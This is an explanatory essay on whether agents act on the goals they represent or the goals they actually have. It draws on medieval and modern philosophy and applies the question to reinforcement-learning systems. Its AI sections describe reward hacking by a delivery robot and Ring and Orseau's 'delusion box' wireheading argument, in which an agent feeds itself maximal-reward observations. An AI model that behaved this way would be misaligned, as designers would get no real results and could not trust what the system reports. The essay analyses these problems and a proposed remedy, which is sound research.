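# Whether agents act on the goals they represent or on the goals they actually have

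## What it means for an agent to have a goal

A goal is what an agent acts for the sake of. People have goals, and engineers also speak of the goals of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word has several meanings, and when an agent makes a mistake, its goal in one sense differs from its goal in another. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Suppose he mixes it with tonic and drinks it.

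In Bernard Williams's example, a man drinks from a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin. It is natural to say that he wanted gin, though in a way he also wanted to drink what was in the bottle. Williams allowed for both descriptions, but his own concern was whether the man had a reason to drink. He found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet the man's desire and belief explain why he drank, in the same form as they would if the bottle had held gin. Williams concluded that a desire gives no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the act will serve it. The desire to drink what is in this bottle exists only because of the man's mistake. The desire for gin would survive its correction, but drinking from this bottle would not satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia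 of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* points out that the man would not want to drink the stuff if he realised what it was. This is some evidence that his goal was gin and not the contents of the bottle.

There was no gin within reach to act on the man. He had an idea of gin and believed the bottle held some. But he wanted gin itself, and thinking about it would not have satisfied him. He liked gin because of earlier drinks and, before those, the evolution of a nervous system that responds to alcohol. So when an agent acts for a goal, does the goal move the agent as the agent understands it, as it really is, or through the process that shaped the agent? Medieval philosophers debated this as a question about ends. It has returned with AI, where what designers intend, what they specify, what training rewards and what a system represents can all differ.

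### Causes, representations and descriptions

The older vocabulary comes from Aristotle, for whom a cause is an answer to the question "why?". The *efficient cause* of a change is where the change comes from, and its *final cause* is what the change is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains the two with a bronze statue. The efficient cause is the sculptor's art of bronze-casting, and the final cause is the statue, since the sculptor makes the model, prepares the mould and pours the metal for its sake. In Williams's case, the man's desire, his belief and the movement of his arm are efficient causes, and the final cause is a drink of gin. Final causes are awkward in that the statue does not exist when the work on it begins, and the man's drink of gin never exists at all.

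Aristotle thought there could be ends without minds. On his view, front teeth grow sharp for biting and molars grow broad for chewing, though nothing in the process has beliefs or desires. Åkerlund, in *Models of Finality*, calls this a non-intentionalist conception of ends and contrasts it with an intentionalist one, on which an end requires an agent with intentions. He counts Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle, and John Buridan, a fourteenth-century master at Paris, as intentionalists. Modern philosophy of biology explains ends without minds in terms of *selected functions*. A selected function is the effect for which evolution, or training, kept a trait or mechanism. Martínez (2025), *Mental Representation*, gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. A doctor can use the noise, but only pumping is the heart's function, and a heart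 that fails to pump is malfunctioning.

If an agent has a mind, or something like one, we can distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the state inside the agent that represents something, and the content is what it represents. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. In the man's case, the vehicle is presumably some pattern of activity in his brain, and the content is gin. "His idea of gin moved him" can therefore mean that a brain state moved his arm, which hardly anyone would deny, or that gin moved him insofar as he had it in mind, which is a philosophical claim.

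Martínez distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which gets its recipient to bring something about. The man's belief that the bottle holds gin is indicative, and it is false. His desire for gin is imperative. It describes nothing, so it can be satisfied or unsatisfied but not false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a desire's content determines which parts of the world are relevant to whether it is satisfied. A glass of petrol therefore leaves the man's desire for gin unsatisfied, even if he firmly believes the glass holds gin.

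An agent can also have a goal without knowing what would fulfil it. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), the philosopher W. V. Quine noted that "I want a sloop" is ambiguous. The speaker may want a particular boat, or may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Delia Graff discusses a similar sentence, "Harry wants to meet the mayor of Kenai". Harry may want to meet a particular person who happens to be the mayor, or he may want to meet whoever holds the office and have no idea who that is. In the second case, his goal is *held under a description* (philosophers call this *de dicto*), so he can describe whom he wants to meet without knowing who fits the description. Suppose a friend of Williams's drinker asks the barman for whatever the drinker is having. Her goal has a definite object, but she does not know what it is, so she has an obvious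 motive to find out. The drinker lacks this motive because he thinks he already knows.

### Policy, reward and training

The same distinctions arise in engineering. A parcel-delivery robot, for example, has at each moment some record of what its sensors have registered and what it has done, and it must make its next movement. Its *policy* is the rule that leads from that record to an action, sometimes with an element of chance. In a modern system, nobody writes this rule by hand. An artificial neural network computes it using a very large set of numbers, which are adjusted during *training*. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the robot tries things out, a program scores each attempt with a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm alters the network so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely in similar circumstances. After training,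 the robot can keep using its policy without receiving any reward.

Textbooks often call reward the agent's goal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define the agent's goal as, roughly, getting as much reward as it can over the long run. Abel and Ho, in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), trace this idea to the "reward hypothesis", which identifies a goal with maximizing accumulated reward. Lionel Levine cautions in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward once it is in use.

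A reward conveys less than a goal in the ordinary sense. Abel and Ho stress that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. It has meaning only through the ranking of policies it helps produce, and different sets of numbers can produce the same ranking. There are also some wishes that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and not on what came before, cannot express. Abel and Ho report a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment of the standard type, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward can express. To express the division, a reward would have to give every acceptable policy a higher expected total than every unacceptable one.

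A street with two houses shows how this happens. Suppose the robot's designers want it to use the front door at both houses or the side door at both, so that residents know where to look. For front-then-front to beat front-then-side, the reward at the second house, $r_2$, must be larger for the front door than for the side door. For side-then-side to beat side-then-front, the reverse must be true, so no choice of $r_2$ works. A reward that also depended on which door the robot used at the first house would solve the problem, but the designers would have to see the need for it.

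### Five senses of "goal" in one robot

The designers of the delivery robot want parcels to reach the people who ordered them. This is their *intended goal*. They cannot easily observe whether this happens, so they write down a *specified objective* that they can measure, the number of parcels scanned on the right doorstep. The training program then gives a *reward*, say 1 whenever the log records a doorstep scan and 0 otherwise.

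The network may also contain a *represented goal*, a state of affairs that the robot represents internally and that guides its choices. If the robot has trained only at houses with doormats, a representation of "parcel on a doormat" would have guided it just as well as "parcel on the doorstep" or "parcel with its owner", so training may have left it with any of these. The robot's *behavioural goal* is the goal that best explains and predicts its movements, whatever is inside it.

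Researchers at DeepMind draw a similar three-part division, which MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* summarises as wish, design and behaviour. It has no separate category for the reward or for what the system represents, and much of the present dispute concerns those two. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes an AI system in Aristotelian terms as an artefact whose ends come from outside, through training objectives, deployment constraints and evaluation regimes. It also says that nothing in an artefact confines it to the function its makers intended.

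During training, the robot's behavior fits all of these goals. It comes up the path, sets the parcel on the mat and scans it. The log records a doorstep scan, the program issues a reward of 1, and the owner later takes the parcel in. An observer who used any one of the goals to predict the robot's movements would be right every time. After training, the robot comes to a house with no mat on the step.

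| Sense of "goal" | In the robot's case | What would serve it at a house without a doormat |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | The parcel gets to the person who ordered it | Ringing the bell and handing it over, or leaving it somewhere dry |
| Specified objective | Parcels scanned on the right doorstep | Putting it on the bare step and scanning it, even in heavy rain |
| Reward | 1 for each doorstep scan in the log | Anything that makes the log record a scan, including scanning the label and driving off with the parcel |
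| Represented goal | Perhaps "parcel on a doormat" | Taking it to the neighbour's doormat, or fetching a mat from somewhere |
| Behavioural goal | Whichever goal best predicts its movements | Nothing yet: what the robot does here will help to decide between the candidates |

The entry for reward describes a robot that has come to pursue reward. The reward is a number and contains no instructions, and the training program may no longer be running by the time the robot reaches this house.

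The entry for the represented goal includes "perhaps" because the robot may not represent any goal. Its policy could be a chain of reflexes, one of which lowers the parcel whenever a bristly texture fills the downward camera. Such a robot might stop in front of a bare step. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from desires, which may fail to control behaviour, and from habits, which do not combine with new knowledge as goals do. On their account, if the robot represents "parcel on a doormat" and then learns that the owner keeps a mat by the back door, it should go round to the back. Even if the robot passed this test, its engineers might not know what goal it represents. They might find a pattern of activity in the network that appears whenever a mat comes into view, which would be a candidate for the vehicle, without knowing whether its content is a doormat, a doorstep or a place where rewards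 come.

Behaviour at the bare step will not settle everything either, since what an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. Levine gives the standard way of keeping the two apart. A utility function $u$ gives a value to each possible course of events $\tau$. The agent's *world model*, its internal representation of how its surroundings work, gives each course of events a probability $Q_\pi(\tau)$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected value:

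$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$$

The probabilities here are the agent's own and need not match the world. Williams's drinker fits the formula well, since his $u$ favours futures in which he drinks gin and his $Q$ gives high probability to the bottle containing gin. Levine's drone has the friendly goal of delivering a pizza, but its map marks a highway as the address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A robot that leaves a parcel on the neighbour's mat may have the goal of leaving parcels on doormats, or it may be trying to reach the right doorstep using a map with two house numbers swapped. The same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal, and no amount of observation can distinguish them without further assumptions.

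### Four views

Philosophers and AI researchers have defended four main views of what it means for a goal to move an agent. On the first, a goal moves an agent only as the agent knows or represents it, so the drinker acted on gin as he conceived it, and the robot can act only on what it represents. On the second, an agent wants the thing itself, and its idea of the thing only directs it there. On the third, a historical view, the goal is the effect for which evolution or training selected the agent's dispositions. On the fourth, a behavioural view, an agent's goal is whichever one best explains and predicts what it does, regardless of its internal mechanism.

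## The view that a goal moves an agent only as known

Philosophers who hold that a goal moves an agent only as the agent knows it can generalise from cases like Williams's example, in which a man mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If someone secretly replaced the petrol with gin, he would still pour, mix and drink exactly as before. If the petrol stayed and a friend told him what it was, he would put the bottle down. His action depends on what he thinks is in the bottle, whatever it actually contains. "Known" is used loosely here to cover anything an agent perceives, imagines or believes, rightly or wrongly. On this view, an agent cannot act for the sake of something he has no idea of, although it can still trip or poison him.

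### Wanting what seems good

Plato came close to this view in his dialogue *Meno*. Meno proposes that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them, and Socrates asks whether anyone desires bad things. Meno thinks some people do, and that some of them know the things are bad. Socrates argues that nobody desires a thing they know is bad. Whoever knows a thing is bad knows it will harm him. Harm makes people miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. So people who desire bad things must think they are good.

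Socrates' argument needs the further premise that nobody wants a thing without also wanting the effects he expects from it. Without that premise, the argument cannot rule out a smoker who knows that cigarettes will harm him, does not want the harm, and wants a cigarette anyway. But this smoker is compatible with the view that a goal has to appear to an agent in order to move him, because something about the cigarette still appeals to him.

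Plato, in *Gorgias*, separates what an agent wants from what seems best to him. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, admires orators because, like tyrants, they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates replies that tyrants and orators do what they think best but nothing that they want. He argues that when people act for the sake of something, they want that thing and not the act itself. A patient who drinks a painful medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth. A tyrant has a rival killed because he thinks it will do him good, so if it does him harm, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted. Polus calls this "monstrous and absurd", and ordinary usage partly supports him, since we do say that the tyrant wanted his rival dead. Socrates's distinction is still useful for explaining the killing. On his account, the tyrant wanted his real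 good, but he had his rival killed because doing so seemed good to him.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether we wish for the good or for the apparent good, and he finds a problem with each answer. If we wish only for what is good, then someone who chooses badly was not wishing for the thing he chose. If we wish for whatever appears good, then nothing is by nature an object of wish, and there are only the different things that seem good to different people. Aristotle concludes that the good is the object of wish without qualification, while the apparent good is the object of wish for each person. In a person of good character, the two coincide. A defender of the view that goals move agents only as known can accept all of this and add that a real good that appears good to nobody will not move anybody to act.

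### How a goal could cause anything before it exists

Plato and Aristotle's discussions of desire leave a difficulty about causes. When an action begins, its goal usually does not exist yet. Medieval philosophers knew the difficulty as an objection to final causes:

1. A cause comes before its effect, or at least does not come after it.
2. A goal comes into existence after the action that someone takes for its sake, and as a result of that action.
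3. Therefore, a goal does not cause the action that someone takes for its sake.

John Duns Scotus, who taught at Oxford and Paris around 1300, discussed a version of the argument that does not mention time. If an end exists, nobody still has to achieve it. If it does not exist, it cannot cause anything, because "a non-being is the cause of nothing". This version also covers goals that never come about, such as the drink of gin that Williams's man never has.

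Baruch Spinoza made the objection famous in the seventeenth century, in the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics*. He wrote that the doctrine of final causes "turns Nature completely upside down", because it treats causes as effects and puts what comes later first. In his chapter of Perler's *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* (2001), Robert Pasnau explains the point with Spinoza's example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. If the stone fell in order to kill him, his death is a cause of the fall that produced it.

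Spinoza allowed that people act on account of ends, and denied only that all of nature does. Jonathan Bennett, a modern commentator, thought Spinoza must have meant the more radical claim that even our present thoughts about the future do not explain our actions. Otherwise, Bennett wrote, the appendix is "a noisy assault on a minuscule target", since nobody could plausibly believe that future events cause present ones. Pasnau answers that the target was large, because late medieval philosophers widely agreed that a future event could cause present ones.

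Spinoza's objection applies less to Aristotle, whose final causes explain things and do not have to move them. Åkerlund warns that much criticism of Aristotle's final causes concerns what later philosophers read into them. Pasnau's *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages* (2020) describes how medieval philosophers changed Aristotle's account. They tended to model every cause on the efficient cause, and they thought of an end as a particular thing, such as the ship a shipbuilder is working on. They then had to explain how a ship that did not exist yet could get its builder to work.

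### Avicenna, Aquinas and Scotus

The explanation they cited most often came from Avicenna, the Persian philosopher who died in 1037. He raised an objection to his own view, asking why the end should be called a prior cause when it is the effect of all the other causes. His answer is easiest to follow with an example, such as a woman walking to the market to meet a friend.

1. Before she sets out, the meeting does not exist in the world, but it exists in her soul, since she has it in mind.
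2. As it exists in her soul, the meeting gets her to walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ibn Sina's Natural Philosophy* explain that for Avicenna the final cause is the cause of the efficient cause's acting.
3. Her walking brings about the meeting in the world, where it comes last and is an effect.
4. The meeting is therefore a cause as it exists in the soul and an effect as it exists in the world. Putting these together, one can say that it causes its own coming into existence.

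The objection assumed that a goal exists only after the action. Avicenna replies that this is true only of its existence in the world.

His reply works only if the meeting in the woman's mind and the meeting at the market are in some sense the same thing. If she has only a picture of a meeting in mind, then the picture caused her walk, and the meeting did not. Avicenna held that a mind and a thing outside it can share a form. He rejected the Aristotelian saying that the soul becomes what it understands, because a thing that turns into something else no longer exists, but he did hold that "the forms of things subsist in the soul". What it is to be a human being, for example, is the same in reality and in thought. A tune is a rough comparison, since the same tune can exist on paper for years before anyone plays it.

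In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that the end is last in execution but first in the agent's intention, and that acting for an end requires some knowledge of it. He reasoned that something must direct an agent to a definite effect, or "it would no more do one thing than another". Rational agents direct themselves by forming an intention, which they can do only because they grasp what an end is. Meno's question in Plato's dialogue, how anyone can look for what he does not know, is awkward for this requirement.

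An agent can know its end without deliberating. Aquinas borrowed from Avicenna the example of a harpist, who knows what she is playing but would play badly if she stopped to deliberate about each note of a chord.

Scotus called Avicenna's view the common opinion, and used it to escape the dilemma about existence. The end can be a cause because it exists in the agent's thoughts, and the agent can still set about achieving it because it does not exist in the outside world. Scotus called this existence in thought *objective existence*, which is almost the opposite of what a modern reader would expect the term to mean. He used the same idea to explain how we can think of a rose in front of us. The rose acts on our eyes as the sun acts on a rock, but the rock does not have the sun in mind, so Scotus thought that cognition needed a further kind of presence. His account explains how the end can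 exist before the action, but it does not make the end's causal power any clearer to a reader who finds objective existence mysterious.

### Things without minds

If an end can work only from within a mind, a mindless thing can have an end only because some mind directs it to that end. Aquinas accepted this and gave the example of an arrow, which flies towards a target because an archer sends it. He compared all of nature that lacks reason to an instrument in God's hands. Al-Kindī, a ninth-century philosopher in the Arabic tradition, had used a similar image for efficient causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* describes his example, in which an archer who means to kill an animal is the remote cause of its death, and the arrow, which gets its force from the archer, is the proximate cause.

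Aristotle suggested that a natural thing could have its direction within itself. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he wrote, the wood would produce a ship by nature. He compared nature to a doctor who treats himself. Aquinas, however, took the passage to mean that the art could be in the wood only if a shipbuilder could somehow put it there, as God puts inclinations into natural things. Pasnau points out that modern biological explanations would not count as explanations by ends on this medieval view. Oaks may grow tall because tall ancestors got more light, but no oak foresees rising above its neighbours. The historical view of goals does accept this kind of explanation.

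Avicenna may not have drawn the line where Aquinas did. Pasnau's chapter in Perler quotes him as saying that an end is a cause only if something represents it "within a soul or something like a soul". *Analysis and Critique of the Philosophical Foundations of Avicenna's Argument*, a 2025 article in Persian, reads him as allowing natural things to reach their ends without awareness or intention. Aquinas thought that animals could not direct themselves to an end because they lack the concept of one. William of Ockham, writing in the fourteenth century, disagreed and thought it was enough that an animal desires something.

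If nothing in the delivery robot represents a parcel, a doorstep or an owner, then on Aquinas's account it has an end only as the arrow does, and the end belongs to its designers. Aquinas holds that God gives each thing the inclination he intends it to have, but the robot's designers can't be sure of doing the same. So if we say that the robot's end is whatever they intended, we still know little about where it will put the parcel.

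### Whether the thought replaces the goal

Aquinas says that the end is a cause, and that it acts by way of the agent's thought. For Avicenna, too, the final cause is the future event itself, as someone conceives it. Pasnau's chapter in Perler contrasts this view with what it calls the concessive approach, which gives in to the objection by holding that the thought of the end causes the action and the end itself causes nothing. The chapter argues that the medieval philosophers did not take that approach. In the drinker's case, Avicenna's view is that gin moved the man, and could do so because he had it in mind, whereas on the concessive approach a thought about gin moved his arm.

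Anneliese Maier took Avicenna to mean that the cause is the idea of the goal, not the goal outside the mind, which nobody has yet achieved. Pasnau thinks she missed the point, though he admits that they both relied on a single text in translation. Francisco Suárez, in the late sixteenth century, read Aquinas as holding that the end moves us by its real existence and that the thought of it is only a necessary condition.

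John Buridan took the concessive approach for most ends. He wrote that if you ask an old woman why she is going to the market, she will say she is going for the sake of buying a tunic. Buridan agreed that everyone talks this way, but he thought it was shorthand and that her desire to buy a tunic is what moves her. He argued that an effect must depend on its cause. A doctor's intention to heal Socrates does not depend on Socrates getting well, because the doctor will intend to heal him even if he is incurable.

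This is a strong argument against treating a future event as a cause. Pasnau agrees that it defeats a view on which the doctor's end is a particular event, Socrates's recovery. He suggests that the end could instead be something more abstract, such as health. The doctor can want to make Socrates healthy only if she has some grasp of what health is, and this does not depend on how the treatment goes. But anyone who holds this view has to explain what sort of thing health is, apart from healthy people, and how it affects a doctor. Pasnau doubts that avoiding the argument is worth taking on these further problems.

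Distinguishing the vehicle of a desire from its content helps settle part of the dispute. The vehicle of the doctor's desire, some state of her brain, exists before she acts and can move her hand. Its content, that Socrates be healthy, explains why she reaches for this medicine and not another. A defender of the concessive approach can grant that the content matters to the explanation without granting that the future recovery helps cause the action. But he gives up Avicenna's claim that the thing in her mind is the very thing she hopes to bring about. The claim that the goal itself moves her therefore depends on the shared forms, unless someone can defend it in another way.

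### Davidson and wayward causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the concessive approach its best-known modern form in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He argued that when someone acts for a reason, the reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire or a passing urge, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Williams's drinker wants to drink a gin and tonic and believes that drinking what is in his glass would be doing so. Davidson held that the desire and the belief together cause the action. Both exist before the man lifts the glass, so nothing in the future has to act on him.

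Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man wants to visit his sister and to avoid his landlord, and he takes a train to her town. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went only to avoid the landlord, something must connect the trip with that desire and not with the other. Davidson thought the connection was causal, and challenged his opponents to find another.

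But a desire and a belief can cause the action they favour without the agent acting for that reason. Davidson gave an example in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not loosen it intentionally. Philosophers call this a *wayward* or *deviant causal chain*. It seems that a desire and a belief must cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is.

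Some causal chains go wrong only after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's cases, which he credited to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. A common reply is that an agent brings about a result intentionally only if it happens roughly as he planned. This explains why the man did not kill his victim intentionally, but it does not help with the climber, who had not yet formed a plan.

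A better reply to the climber's case is that when a climber lets go on purpose, his intention controls his fingers as his hand opens. If he had meant to let the rope out slowly, his hand would have opened slowly. Fingers that slip from nerves do not adjust in this way. Christopher Peacocke developed a reply of this sort in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). In his version, the details of a movement must depend systematically on the content of the intention behind it.

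Some odd cases satisfy the requirement. In one, a scientist reads a paralysed man's intentions from his brain and decides each time to stimulate his muscles to match. The man's movements follow his intentions closely, but they also depend on the scientist's decisions, and people disagree about whether the man is acting. One could exclude causal chains that pass through a second person's choices. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe suspect that such repairs will never end, because nobody can say what the right kind of causation is without already relying on the idea of acting for a reason.

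Even without a complete definition, the climber's case shows that an idea of a goal can cause behaviour without guiding it. The frightening thought loosened the climber's grip much as a loud noise might have. An agent acts on a goal as represented only if the content of the representation shapes what the agent does, including how it corrects itself along the way. An experimenter can look for this by changing only what the agent represents and observing whether its behaviour changes to match.

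## The view that agents want the thing itself and not their idea of it

An idea can guide an action without being what the agent wants. A woman who walks every morning for her health must have some idea of health, but she already has that idea before she sets out. If the idea were what she wanted, she would have no reason to walk. Several medieval philosophers concluded that the end of an action is the thing outside the mind, and that the thought of it has a different role.

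### Averroes's bath and Ockham's walk

Averroes used the example of a bath to distinguish what moves us to act from the end we act for. The passage is in his commentary on Aristotle's *Metaphysics* and is given in Pasnau's chapter in Perler. A bath has one form in the soul and another outside it, and the form in the soul makes us desire the one outside. The bath in the soul is therefore an agent, and the bath outside is the end of the movement it causes. Avicenna had given both roles to a single thing that exists in two ways, whereas Averroes made the thought an efficient cause and the bath outside the soul the final cause.

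William of Ockham tried to reconcile Avicenna and Averroes, but his version favours Averroes. He agreed with Avicenna that nobody can love an end that is in no way present to the mind. But he held that a person who loves health loves it as it is outside the soul, not as something in the mind, and walks and abstains from things for its sake. Similarly, a builder already has the idea of a castle and wants an actual castle on a hill.

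The health that the walker is after does not exist yet. Scotus gave it an existence in thought, but Ockham held that something can be a cause even if it does not exist. To show that something is not a cause, he replied, one must also show that nobody loves or desires it, and people do love and desire things that do not exist. He added that when someone thinks of a rose as it is outside the soul, it does not follow that there is now a rose outside the soul. Pasnau finds this a plausible way to defend final causes. He sees being motivated by things that do not exist as no more mysterious than thinking about them or fearing the future.

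The comparison has a gap, however, because being able to think about absent things does not show that they can cause anything. I can think about Homer without Homer doing anything to me now. Ockham himself called the end's movement metaphorical because "nothing is really acquired from it". He also wrote that a true cause is something whose presence brings the effect and whose absence removes it. Health that the walker never gains does not meet this condition, because the walker goes out anyway.

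John Buridan held that an end can be a cause only if it already exists, because what does not exist cannot cause anything. A man who builds a house does so both to have a house and for his own sake. Buridan denied that the house is a cause, since it results from the building, but the man exists from the start and so can be a cause.

Buridan has the stronger argument about causes, but the desire he substitutes for a future end still has an object. The old woman in his example goes to the market because she desires a tunic, and only a tunic will satisfy that desire. Ockham's remarks about health are therefore good evidence of what the walker wants, but not of what makes her walk.

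### Suárez on knowledge and nearness

Francisco Suárez set out both positions at length in *Disputatio XXIII De causa finali in communi*, the twenty-third of his *Metaphysical Disputations*. He defended the same answer more briefly in *De fine hominis*, disp. 1, sect. 3 (translated by Sydney Penner in 2011). His opponents held that an end moves us by the being it has in our knowledge. One of their main arguments was this:

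1. If a cause needs one thing, and only that thing, in order to act, then that thing is the source of its power.
2. An end does not need to exist in order to move someone, but that person does need to know it.
3. Therefore, an end has its power to move us from being known.

Suárez accepted the second step and thought that an end need not even be possible, as long as the agent believes it is. Schmid (2022), in *Francisco Suárez on Causation*, gives the example of the Holy Grail, which can be a final cause for anyone who believes that it exists and thinks it good to find. A real treasure does not motivate anyone if nobody knows about it.

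Suárez held that a cause can need something that is not the source of its power. An efficient cause usually has to be near the thing it acts on, but nearness is only a condition of its acting. A fire warms a pot only from close by, but the fire's heat is what warms it. He held that knowledge similarly brings an end near to the will, the power by which we want and choose things, and that the end's goodness then moves the will. The goodness of health, he argued, lies in having it and not in thinking of it. People who set out to get healthy or rich do not intend to think about health or money.

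Suárez supported this view by arguing that an agent's effort tends towards whatever will bring the will to rest. The thought of health does not bring a sick person's will to rest, and if she gets no further, we say that her intention has been frustrated. So she was aiming at health in its *real being*, by which Suárez means health as something to have in reality, whether or not it exists yet.

But people can also come to rest by mistake. A patient who wrongly believes she has recovered will stop taking her medicine and feel content. Her belief brought her to rest, although she is still ill. Suárez can reply that her intention has failed without her noticing, but then her contentment no longer shows what she was aiming at. A choice made beforehand is better evidence. Suppose a doctor offers her either a cure or a drug that will only make her feel certain she is cured. If she wants health,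 she will refuse the drug, even though she knows she would have no complaints after taking it.

Suárez made an exception for people who want only to know something. Someone looking at a rose may want just to look at it and consider it, without wishing to own it. In that case, knowing the rose is part of the end as well as a condition of wanting it. But the looking is something real that the person wants to do, so Suárez did not think the exception threatened his general rule.

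### How much Suárez concedes

One of Suárez's examples fits the opposing view better. Giving alms is good, but he agreed that if someone thinks it is bad and wills to do it, that act of will is bad. The character of the choice seems to depend on what the person apprehends. Suárez therefore conceded that the end itself changes if a person apprehends a different thing, or different properties in the same thing, but not if the person merely apprehends the same thing more clearly or dimly. He extended his comparison with nearness to cover this: nearness does not heat a pot, but it matters what we bring near, because ice affects the pot differently than fire does.

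The phrase "the object moves us as apprehended" therefore has two meanings. Suárez says it is false if it means that the act of apprehending moves us, but true if it means that what we apprehend in the object moves us. This is close to the distinction between vehicle and content. With it, those who hold that a goal moves an agent only as known recover most of what they need to explain behaviour, because an agent's choices still follow what it apprehends.

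Suárez could even explain Williams's drinker. He held that some true goodness always moves the will, and that we err by ascribing it to the wrong thing. A man who pursues something he wrongly thinks delightful is looking for true delight. On this view, the drinker is drawn by what is pleasant about gin and ascribes it to a bottle of petrol.

The concession does not extend to what would satisfy the agent. Two women may go on exactly the same walks, one because she wants health and the other because she wants the comfort of believing she is healthy. Only the second has a reason to take a drug that produces just the belief. A defender of the opposing view can accept this too, by saying that the content of the first woman's desire is health and not the thought of health. The two sides therefore agree on this point once they distinguish the vehicle of a desire from its content. Suárez himself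 suspected that the disagreement came almost entirely from an ambiguity in the words.

They still disagree about whether the end is a cause. Suárez thought it was and, like many before him, called its influence a "metaphorical motion". Penner's *Motio Metaphorica* (2025) describes this as the end drawing the will to itself while the will exercises a physical motion. Schmid reads Suárez as describing a single movement, which is efficient causation insofar as it comes from the will and final causation insofar as the object attracts the will. Schmid reports that some scholars think this account eliminates final causes and others think it reduces them to efficient ones. Penner defends Suárez against such charges. If the attraction adds only a direction towards an object to the movement, Buridan could have accepted it without calling it a cause.

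### The delusion box

In 2011 the AI researchers Ring and Orseau studied a choice much like the patient's, but for artificial agents. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) reports their argument and proposes a way to build agents that refuse their equivalent of the drug.

At each step $t$ an agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. Its history so far is $h = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$, and a utility function $u$ gives every history a value between 0 and 1. For a reinforcement-learning agent, as Ring and Orseau define it, each observation includes a reward $r_t$, and the utility of a history is the latest reward in it:

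$$u(h) = r_{|h|}$$

Here $|h|$ is the number of steps in the history. The agent chooses actions to maximize expected total utility up to a fixed horizon.

Ring and Orseau then gave the agent a *delusion box*, a program $d$ that it can choose along with its ordinary action. The agent receives $d(o_e)$ instead of the environment's observation $o_e$. It can therefore choose a program that turns every observation into one with the highest possible reward.

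At first the agent may doubt that such a box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone, which is less than 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$ to the agent, since it gets a reward of 1 whenever the box is real. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $\bar r p + (1 - p)$, and this is generous, because it allows the agent a full reward if there turns out to be no box. So the agent will use the box whenever

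$$p > \bar r p + (1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 from honest work, it will use the box once it is more than about 71% sure that the box exists. It can become arbitrarily sure by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though formal, are not complete proofs.

They reached the same conclusion about an agent that gets utility when its observations show it has reached a goal, and about one that gets utility by predicting its next observation correctly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the predictor chooses the box because its output is easier to predict than the world. An agent that seeks knowledge will not consistently use the box, because it may learn less from a program it supplied itself than from its surroundings.

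Hibbard regards the box as a formal version of *wireheading*, a word that comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. The deluded agent has failed from its designers' point of view but succeeded completely by its own utility function, which depends on the input that the box supplies. The agent resembles Suárez's admirer of the rose, except that someone who wants to see a real rose would object to having a picture put over her eyes.

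### Valuing what the model represents

Hibbard looked for a remedy in how people judge things they cannot see. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from his mental model of them that they were reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid any delusion about them.

His proposal has two steps. The agent first uses its history to find the most probable model of its environment:

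$$q_0 = \lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $q$ is a candidate model, written as a program with an element of chance. $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that this program would produce the history, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The model has internal states, which can stand for parts of the world that the agent does not observe. If $z$ is a possible history of those states, the utility of the agent's own history is

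$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

In words, the agent works out what has probably been going on in the world, and it values that.

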